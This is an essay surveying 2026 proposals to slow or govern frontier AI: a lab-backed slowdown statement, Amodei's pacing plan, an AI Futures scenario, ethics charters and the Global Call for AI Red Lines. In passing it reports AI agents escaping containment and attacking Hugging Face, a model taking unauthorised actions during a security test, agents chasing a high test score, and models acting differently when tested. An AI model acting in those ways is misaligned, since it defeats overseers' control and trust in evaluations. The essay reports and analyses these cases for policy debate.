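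A first-day copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) preserved in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signers included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reported. The 2023 letter had come largely from people outside these companies.

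The signers were still only about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to a count that Zvi reproduces, which uses employee numbers from LinkedIn. They also wanted different things. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Another OpenAI signer opposed stopping altogether. The signatures are therefore good evidence that the signers support preparing for a slowdown, but much weaker evidence that they support slowing down.

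Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement gave up too much for this breadth. It opens by saying that AI could bring a much better future but that the outcome "is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers praising the commute a new bridge would allow while disagreeing about whether the bridge was likely to collapse. Zvi agreed that the wording was vague about the danger but thought the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer senior people.

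### The summer's incidents and Amodei's call

By the time the statement appeared, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' July escape and their attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic soon reported incidents of its own, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, concluded that OpenAI's agents had been trying to get a high test score rather than following a longer-term scheme (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

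This did little to reassure Amodei. On 12 September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He has unusually good access to the systems, but he gave no calculation for this forecast. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, in The Times of Israel, reports that a few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

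Amodei went further than the July statement by saying that companies must slow down now. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
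3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

*From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, described this as a call for a pause. But Amodei had written that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that companies spend longer on each model's safety and that outsiders verify this. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act independently or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to prevent such behaviour, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the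 risk.

Elon Musk replied that Dario Amodei was right, a 2026 article by Bates, *'Dario is right'*, reported. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Altman's post did not say how much OpenAI would slow down. Not every leading company agreed. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued in The Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be confined to a few institutions.

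In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is hard to reconcile with the June report, in which Anthropic said it expected to pause if its rivals verifiably did. A pause might become feasible once there are ways to verify it, but if it is also undesirable, building them would still not justify a pause.

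### Plan A

The most detailed version of a joint slowdown is Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two countries agree in 2029 not to race. Companies in both continue to improve their models slowly until 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts and the governments pause frontier development until 2040. According to Gan's summary of the terms, during the pause each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities and make their research transparent.

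MIRI's draft treaty would cap training below the level of models already in use. Plan A would let AI become far more capable first, presumably so that it could help with safety research during the pause. The slow decade is meant for solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Society would still change quickly, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

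The dates may be too late. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Jack Clark put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. If Clark is right, the 2029 agreement would probably come after the event it is meant to control. Gan's example also suggests that a pause could stop being worthwhile for both countries well before five years had passed.

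The group has since suggested that the United States might start with domestic rules. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that these would slow China too. Gan's model supports part of this argument. In the model, a country six months behind the leader gets about 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, so it would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. But Gan also finds that some domestic limits raise the risk worldwide, because they slow the leader late in the process and let a racing rival catch up when AI is most dangerous.

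### Whether the companies are serving themselves

Anthropic would profit if everyone slowed down while it was ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the June report appeared days after the company reportedly filed for the sale. Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to their own advantage. A trillion-dollar company, for example, can afford audits that might ruin a small competitor.

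Altman and Musk backed the call even though a freeze might leave their companies behind Anthropic, which is evidence against the idea that the call serves Anthropic alone. A slowdown could still protect all the established companies from newcomers, and competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. Karpf's question about who should set the pace therefore matters more than anyone's motives. A limit written by legislators and checked by outsiders would be harder for the companies to weaken than one they negotiated among themselves. Amodei's November proposals move toward such a limit, though he would still be helping to write the rules.

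The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists another criticism of the July statement, that the companies are asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. They have stopped some of it. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI also added monitoring that automatically pauses a model if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic built a system to block escape attempts and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters.

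These pauses show that a company can stop for weeks without losing its competitive position, which weakens the claim that no company can risk pausing first. But they were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had since begun working with embedded evaluators. Evaluators can report whether a company keeps its commitments, but someone still has to decide what pace they should check for.

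### Whether the conditions can be met

Critics can find their strongest arguments in Anthropic's own account of the conditions. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that countries took decades to build the inspections and trust behind earlier arms treaties. "We don't have that long," they write. Supporters answer that this is a reason to start immediately, and Ball thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

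The companies also have goals for China that may conflict. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety, but he also wants the United States to keep its lead and its export controls on chips. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei seeks. A government that expected a slowdown to keep it in second place would have little reason to join. Plan A avoids some of this difficulty by placing both countries under the same inspections.

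The companies also haven't agreed on what "if needed" means. The July statement names no capability or event that would trigger a slowdown. When OpenAI endorsed it, the company said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Less than seven weeks later, Altman said the world needed to do so now, but he didn't identify any threshold that AI had crossed in between.

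## Agree on shared ethical principles first

When AI companies agree among themselves to slow down, they are still choosing the pace for everyone else, and some religious leaders, former heads of state and scientists object. They think that how fast AI develops and what people use it for are moral questions for humanity as a whole. They want countries to agree on principles before a handful of firms settle those questions by releasing more powerful systems.

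Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI researchers at the Vatican, argued that what AI can do matters less than what purpose it should serve. Safety research can't settle that purpose, because engineers can test whether a system does what its makers intend but not whether they ought to intend it. If scientists showed that superintelligence was safe, people who had wanted a halt until then could accept it, but people who put ethics first might still object, because even a fully controllable AI could deprive people of meaningful work or leave its owners with most of the power.

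### What the appeals ask for

Bawa Jain states this position most directly in *An Open Letter for the Future of AI*. Jain, who organised a summit of religious leaders at the United Nations in 2000, objects that AI is advancing without "common consent, ethical reflection, or global oversight". He wants a global pause for reflection before companies deploy more powerful systems. He also wants countries to draft a global charter on the ethical use of AI and build new international institutions to govern it. Because he describes a pause on deployment, companies could apparently keep training new models in private during it.

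The letter has very little institutional weight. Its only named signer is Jain, who signs for the Centre for Responsible Leadership, though he mentions "co-signatories across the globe". The letter has no date or signature count, and it doesn't commit any government, church or company to anything. Even the Future of Life Institute's much better-known 2023 letter didn't produce a pause.

The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, issued a declaration in March 2026. Its sixteen signers include Juan Manuel Santos, who won the Nobel Peace Prize as president of Colombia, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who also won it. They want governments to change the direction of AI, but they do not ask for a pause. "AI is here to stay," they write. They reject the arguments that AI moves too quickly to regulate and that competition between countries matters more than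 public safety. Their most urgent concerns are military AI, surveillance and the environmental cost of data centres.

The 2026 declaration does not call for a pause, but three of its sixteen signers, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, had signed the 2023 call for one, so the omission does not mean that all the signers oppose a pause. The Elders had earlier called AI an existential threat and proposed a system modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors. The declaration covers more kinds of harm but has no comparable plan to control them.

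Pope Leo devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, to AI. It was published in May 2026 as *Magnifica Humanitas*. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) summarises its main demands as robust regulation and development for the common good rather than profit. Leo also writes that AI systems have no experiences or bodies and do not know love or responsibility from within. He concludes that they are tools, and he opposes giving them legal personhood because a person harmed by AI would then have no human to hold responsible.

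He returned to these themes on 30 October, at a meeting that the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored with the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body. He said people must be ready to reject some applications of AI, and encouraged states to move toward banning lethal autonomous weapons. He did not ask for a general pause, though some of his audience wanted a sharper change of course. Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*, recalls agreeing with Russell earlier that day that AI's current path is "untenable".

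Jain wants countries to write a charter, but Leo said that "we already know many of the ethical principles" and that effective institutions are the more urgent need. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for people whom AI harms. If he is right, a pause to draft principles would spend time on the easier part of the problem.

The Vatican had already helped to write a set of principles, the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Its first signers, in February 2020, were the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government, according to Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022). Rome Call's *The Call* lists six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Organisations that endorse it must make concrete commitments and report what they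 do, but they do not have to pause anything. Microsoft was already OpenAI's main financial backer when it signed, and it later funded the work that produced GPT-4.

Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Rome Call in 2023. Leaders of other faiths, including Buddhism and Hinduism, followed at a ceremony in Hiroshima in July 2024, which also produced a document on generative AI. The Vatican (2024) described the governance of generative AI as "an ongoing and iterative process". That suggests revising the rules as the technology changes, rather than finishing them before development can continue. Another appeal, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, goes further than the Rome Call by including a right to live free of AI and a demand for universal standards in law as well as ethics.

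### Whether there is a common ethics to write down

Even people who choose to work together can find a shared text hard to write. *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)*, in the newsletter leggezero, describes a working group in Rome whose line-by-line discussions of an AI appeal were "at times heated". A global charter would have to satisfy governments that had not chosen to work together.

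Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much existing guidelines agreed. They collected 84 documents from governments, companies, professional bodies and others, and found eleven principles in them. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Human dignity, which is central to Leo's argument, appeared in only 13, and solidarity in six.

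The documents agreed much less on what these words meant. Under "transparency", some organisations wanted developers to publish source code, while others wanted them to disclose how they used data or a system's limits. Data protection offices and nonprofits tended to propose audits, while companies tended to propose technical fixes. The guidelines also differed on whether developers, whole institutions or the industry were responsible for harm, and on whether an AI system could itself be accountable. None of them defined dignity, beyond specifying that it belongs to humans and not to robots.

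Later reviews found a similar pattern. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared 22 prominent guidelines. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of them, but only four included certification of AI products, which is one way to check whether a product is fair. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, found fairness in all 36 documents it studied and human control of technology in 69%. The largest of these reviews, *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, identified 17 recurring principles in 200 documents from 37 countries. Most of those documents offered no practical way to apply their principles and did not argue for binding law, according to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*.

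Two documents can endorse the same principle but interpret it very differently. Fjeld gives an example, which Corrêa and colleagues repeat. A 2018 white paper backed by the Chinese government treated privacy as compatible with gathering more data about people than they had consented to give. An Indian discussion paper from the same year argued that the public must first understand data collection well enough to give real consent. A reviewer who counts principles would record both papers as supporting privacy.

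These reviews also measure what organisations publish, which may differ from what people believe. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) studied people's views more directly, using an online game in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the player decides who dies. The researchers varied nine features of the dilemmas, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally, to estimate how much each feature swayed the players. Players made about 40 million decisions in 233 countries and territories.

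Players around the world strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They differed mostly in how strong these preferences were. Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 players into three groups they called Western, Eastern and Southern. Players in the Eastern group, which included Japan and Saudi Arabia, favoured the young much less than players in the other two groups did. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally.

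This is good evidence that people share some moral intuitions and weigh them differently, but it has serious limits. The players were volunteers with internet access, and many were young men, so they did not represent their countries. The game also forced them to choose. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020), people could answer that a car should treat everyone equally, and most did for features such as sex and social status.

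A popular preference may also make a bad rule. A German government ethics commission decided in 2017 that self-driving cars must never choose between people by age, although players of the game strongly favoured the young. Countries writing a charter would therefore have to decide whether to follow majority preferences or protect individuals from them.

### Two states and one camera network

Suppose two states sign a framework that requires AI to be fair and to respect human dignity. The first bans its police from using live face recognition to identify passers-by. The second uses it in every railway station to look for people on a police watch list.

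A million people pass the second state's cameras each day, and a tenth of them belong to a minority. The software wrongly matches one in every 10,000 people in the majority to the list, and five in every 10,000 in the minority. The police therefore get about 90 false matches a day from the majority and 50 from the minority. Both states would call it unfair that a tenth of the passengers suffer more than a third of the mistakes.

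The second state's engineers then train the software on more minority faces until the error rates are equal. False matches of minority residents fall to ten a day, and the government declares the system fair. The first state disagrees, because equal error rates do not guarantee equal treatment. If the police moved cameras into minority neighbourhoods so that residents passed them five times as often, false matches would return to 50 a day. The engineers also had to collect more images of minority faces. Jobin and colleagues noted the conflict between gathering diverse data to reduce bias and giving people control over data about themselves.

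The states could disagree about dignity just as sincerely. Some of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed treat automated classification of people as an affront to dignity, and Leo warned that a person entered in a border-control database may become "a mere data point". The second state could reply that people cannot live with dignity if they fear violent crime, and that its cameras protect rich and poor alike.

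Real governments divide along similar lines. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) finds that regions substantially agree on fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability but have different priorities. European guidelines emphasise human agency and privacy, while Chinese policy balances economic growth against social stability and security. China's 2021 personal information law lets the authorities identify people in public places where public security requires it, provided that signs notify the public. The EU's AI Act generally forbids police to use live face recognition in public, with exceptions such as searching for missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or finding suspects in serious crimes.

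The EU rule can decide a case because it contains details that the word "dignity" does not supply. It lists the permitted purposes and limits searches for suspects to certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. A global framework would need similar details to settle the dispute between the two states. It would have to define fairness as equal error rates, equal burdens or something else, and rank security against privacy when they conflict. It would also need to establish who must prove that a system is acceptable and who hears complaints. UNESCO's Recommendation rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance but does not specify when a network of cameras becomes mass surveillance.

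### Who writes the "global" principles

Critics from poorer countries complain that principles described as global mostly come from a few rich countries. Jobin and colleagues' figures support this. The United States and Britain produced more than a third of the documents they counted, while no individual country in Africa or South America produced any. They also counted none from China, and a pause would probably fail without China's participation.

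The imbalance has since shrunk but not disappeared. Corrêa and colleagues included documents from six continents, but they could read only English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, so they could count a Chinese or Arabic text only if someone had translated it. Nanowerk reports that South America, Africa and Oceania were still underrepresented. Guidelines on AI in healthcare show the same bias. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* analysed eight, of which two came from intergovernmental organisations and the rest from high-income countries.

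Foreign principles can still influence people who had no part in writing them. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* examined how Chinese academics discuss AI. Of the 110 works that cited ethical guidelines, more than half cited European ones and about a quarter cited the Chinese government's. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics appeared in 37 works, more than any single Chinese guideline. The European guidelines may be cited often because their principles appeal to people elsewhere, or just because Europe published detailed guidelines early. Either way, Chinese academics do not decide their government's policy.

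A principle's origin does not make it wrong, and governments from every region have accepted similar lists. The complaint is stronger when it concerns priorities. Sustainability and solidarity were among the rarest principles in the documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed, while The Elders argue that data centres are draining water in drought-affected areas and often harm the most vulnerable people. A country that does not build frontier AI may also care more about access to its medical and economic benefits than about slowing it down. A charter that such countries helped draft from the beginning might include a duty to share those benefits, which would cost rich countries much more than a promise of fairness.

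### Whether shared words lead to binding rules

The main objection to starting with principles is that they change little by themselves. AI ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims", writes Hagendorff, quoted in *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace*. Companies that break their own principles may suffer bad publicity, but usually no legal penalty. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether a code influences individuals. They gave eleven ethical scenarios to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Some were asked to consider the code of the ACM, a leading computing association, but they answered much like the rest. Reading a code once is a weak intervention, but many companies' ethics programmes may do little more than that.

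Principles can also do harm if they make inaction look like progress. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) finds a gap between the ethical commitments in government AI strategies and the choices needed to carry them out. It warns that such "ethics washing" could erode public trust. Jobin and colleagues had earlier noted the suspicion that companies publish guidelines to avoid regulation altogether.

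Supporters reply that shared principles have often come before binding law. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a non-binding statement, and states later turned most of it into two treaties. The EU published ethics guidelines for AI in 2019 and passed the AI Act five years later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces four ethical principles to specific articles of the Act. Transparency, for example, became a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark synthetic content.

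These precedents show that principles can become law, but they give less support to pausing AI development until that happens. The human rights treaties were finished in 1966 and took effect in 1976, 28 years after the declaration. The United States has still not ratified the treaty on economic and social rights, and China has not ratified the one on civil and political rights. Space law moved faster, from a declaration of principles in 1963 to a treaty in 1967, but the United States and the Soviet Union already wanted the treaty's main limits. Many other declarations did not lead to treaties, so looking only at those that did makes the method seem more reliable than it is.

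The EU's experience suggests that full moral agreement may not be necessary either. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* finds that the bloc's AI strategies align strongly on regulatory and economic goals but diverge on human-centred principles such as diversity and inclusion. The EU still passed a binding law, but its members already had a common legislature and courts, which supports Leo's view that institutions are scarcer than moral agreement.

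If a pause lasts only until countries agree on the wording of ethical principles, UNESCO's Recommendation has already met that condition. If they must also agree on how to apply the principles to cases like face recognition, any government that benefited from the pause could prolong it by continuing to disagree. Some campaigners would avoid much of this disagreement by asking countries to agree only on what AI must never do.

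## Agree on what AI must never do

Governments that cannot agree on what fairness requires may still agree that no AI system should decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Supporters of red lines want to start with such bans. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines describe them as the "lowest common denominator" for states, since even rivals want to avoid a disaster that would cross their borders. Companies could keep developing AI that the bans do not cover, and countries would not have to agree on what they want from AI.

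The idea appeals to people who disagree about pausing. PauseAI signed the call, and so did Jain's Centre for Responsible Leadership and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa announced the call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society (an AI governance nonprofit) and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The signatories warn of dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, and of growing difficulty in keeping AI under human control. They ask governments to agree on red lines and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

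More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines at its launch, rising to more than 300 people and 90 organisations by July 2026. Several of the signatories work in China, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both backed an earlier statement that called AI risk a global priority. Jackson (2025) points out in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late* that the new call, unlike that statement, demands binding rules.

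The text does not name a single red line. The organisers want scientists and diplomats to define them, and offer examples of two kinds. Limits on *use* restrict what people do with AI:

- handing decisions about launching nuclear weapons to AI
- killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- deceiving users into thinking that an AI system is human

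Limits on *behaviour* restrict what a system does, even if its user asks for it:

- helping to develop weapons of mass destruction
- copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation
- continuing to run when people have lost control of it and want to shut it down

The nuclear example is the best evidence that countries can agree on some limits for AI, because the US and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. But neither country was known to want AI in charge of its arsenal, so neither gave up much by agreeing. Mass surveillance is harder to agree on, because UNESCO's member states have rejected it in principle without specifying what counts as mass surveillance.

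The organisers report that six workshops in five countries independently arrived at the same six areas of concern, including cyberattacks and children's safety. The workshops were not fully independent, since the organisers convened them and had already published their own examples. People can also agree that cyberattacks are dangerous without agreeing on which AI capabilities to ban. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), an account of a London workshop with 76 experts, acknowledges that the participants did not all agree on the red lines it lists.

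For enforcement, the organisers propose a treaty that sets the same rules everywhere, so that companies cannot escape them by moving. Each government would then pass laws to license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would develop the auditing methods and check companies and countries directly. The organisers think the existing network of national AI safety institutes could do some of this work.

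### What makes a red line workable

A workable red line needs a definition clear enough to apply, a test that can reveal a breach, and someone with a duty to act on the result. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that regulators reach a definition by first describing behaviour that is clearly acceptable and behaviour that is clearly not, then working through cases in between until little doubt remains.

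This is difficult for a ban on "power-seeking". An AI agent that obtains more computing power might be accumulating influence or just finishing the job its user gave it. The article's proposed definition of power-seeking is any action that leaves a system substantially more able to achieve its goals in future. Read literally, that would cover an agent that rents a faster server at its user's request.

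Checking compliance matters as much as the wording of a ban, as two of the organisers' own precedents illustrate. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention oversaw the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

Many supporters want AI developers to prove compliance in advance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, suggests doing this with rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Similarly, before a nuclear plant may run, regulators require its operator to show that an accident is extremely unlikely.

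*AI governance through global red lines* concedes that the developers of today's language models "probably" cannot provide such proof, and says they would then have to redesign their systems. If regulators enforced this requirement, they would have to keep most frontier models off the market, perhaps for years. The promise that development can continue outside the red lines therefore depends on how much proof regulators demand, because a strict enough standard would turn narrow prohibitions into a moratorium.

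### Impersonation and self-replication compared

A ban on passing AI off as human is fairly easy to define, because a company either tells its users that they are talking to a machine or does not. Some cases are unclear, such as a character in a game or a disabled person who speaks through a synthetic copy of their voice, but regulators could write exceptions for them. An inspector can test for a breach by opening a chat and asking whether it is a machine. Deceived customers can also complain, and a consumer regulator can fine the business. The EU's AI Act already includes such a rule.

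Penalties for breaking the rule can work even if some offenders escape them. Criminals would ignore the rule, and many could do so with models they had downloaded and run themselves. But police already pursue fraud after it happens, and one more deceptive chatbot does limited harm.

Self-replication looks easier to define than power-seeking, since a model's weights are either on an unauthorised computer or not. But the organisers' example also covers systems that "significantly" improve themselves, which is much vaguer. Participants at The Future Society's workshop noted that developers already use AI to train and improve other AI, so any limit would look arbitrary. The exception for "explicit human authorization" could also let a company approve a year of automated research with one signature and have people check almost none of it.

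Testing is also less informative here. If inspectors run 30,000 trials and see no breach, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. That is probably good enough for a chatbot that occasionally claims to be human. But if AI agents might copy themselves, a rate just under one in 10,000 would still allow nearly 100 escapes in every million runs, and a single escape could be irreversible. The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, but researchers have seen models change their behaviour when they detect a test. A developer might also be slow to notice a real breach. OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped in July 2026.

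A ban on impersonation is easier to police than a ban on self-replication, at least against businesses that a regulator can identify, because outsiders can see a violation and punishing it afterwards still does some good. To enforce a ban on self-replication, inspectors would mostly need to watch a small number of frontier developers instead of every business with a chatbot. But they would need access to those developers' internal systems and would have to prevent the first serious violation.

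### What happened to the deadline

The signatories wanted red lines in force by the end of 2026, but the route the organisers suggested ended with a UN resolution or a joint ministerial statement to start negotiating a treaty. Negotiation, ratification and domestic law would all have come later, so even if every step had succeeded, the red lines would have had no binding enforcement at the deadline.

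Governments have not yet agreed on red lines. The organisers first hoped that a group of willing countries would promote the idea in forums such as the G7, and that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. The organisers' list of progress since the launch includes a workshop held during that summit, but no endorsement. At this year's G7, members committed to coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. That is close to one of the organisers' examples, but many countries already treat that use of AI as a crime.

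The organisers also wanted the UN's new scientific panel on AI to describe red lines that inspectors could verify. The panel presented its first report in July 2026 at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva. According to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres summed up the report's findings as warnings about speed, the concentration of power and the loss of shared truth. He made red lines the second of his four priorities, but he mostly meant protecting human rights and leaving high-stakes decisions in courts, hospitals and policing to people. He did not mention self-replication, though he separately called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

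The organisers had hoped the Dialogue would produce a document setting out clear red lines. Human rights groups had pressed for them beforehand, including Global Partners Digital in *Drawing the Line* (2026). Delegations from 163 countries attended, but the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of agreement that the co-chairs identified: AI's promise and risks, the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights and the need for cooperation. The next Dialogue will take place in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

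Interest grew after the summer's security incidents. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that countries that host or supply AI companies should agree on red lines, with independent verification (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). Two weeks later the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories asked UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. Their statement contains no prohibitions and does not oblige governments to do anything, even to meet when AI crosses a threshold.

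Three days after that, two of the call's organisers and other groups recalled the deadline in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The organisers were still asking governments to open negotiations, and the statement urged them to limit recursive self-improvement until developers could do it safely. The Paris Call that six countries signed in November sets no common limits, and the Secretary-General's latest proposal gives countries another year to develop a global framework. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. When the call was launched, Transformer predicted that American opposition would make concrete action unlikely.

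### Objections and the organisers' replies

Some of the sharpest criticism came from participants in the London workshop, who doubted that regulators could define "material" manipulation or prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological injury. Others worried that companies could delay the rules forever if regulators waited for numerical evidence. The Future Society recommends "uplift studies", which compare the performance of people alone, people using AI, and AI alone on the same task. Such a study can measure how much a model helps someone manipulate others, but governments would still have to decide how much help to allow.

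Governments could borrow thresholds that companies have already written. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, commits the company to stop developing a model with critical cyberattack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. Jackson cites research that found companies keep their voluntary AI commitments only about 52% of the time. Turning such promises into law would give regulators something definite to check.

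Another objection is that the law already covers many of the uses. Fraud is illegal with or without AI, the EU bans social scoring, and China requires providers of generative AI to show that their models will not produce prohibited content. The organisers answer that national rules are a patchwork and that few of them cover the most advanced systems. This is a good reply for limits on how AI systems behave, since few laws address that. For limits on how people use AI, a treaty would mainly make the rules more uniform and help countries pursue offenders abroad.

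Red lines may also take effect too late. A ban on releasing a dangerous model applies only once somebody has built it, and by then thieves could steal the weights or the company could use the model privately to build its successor. The workshop participants proposed earlier triggers that would automatically tighten restrictions or stop development as a model progressed towards a dangerous capability. AI Safety Connect wants safety requirements to cover models that companies use only internally. Both ideas would help, but developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, so the triggers would need to be set well short of the dangerous level. Participants also expected governments to claim national security exemptions and to justify them by pointing to superficial human oversight.

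Pachocki has since proposed a version for the companies themselves, as described in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026). Developers would agree on common capability limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Altman endorsed the idea. Fauchet also supports it but doubts that companies can police themselves, and asks who would measure and enforce the limits. Such a limit would apply before the dangerous capability existed, and would amount to a pause for any company that had already reached the limit.

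## Do not pause

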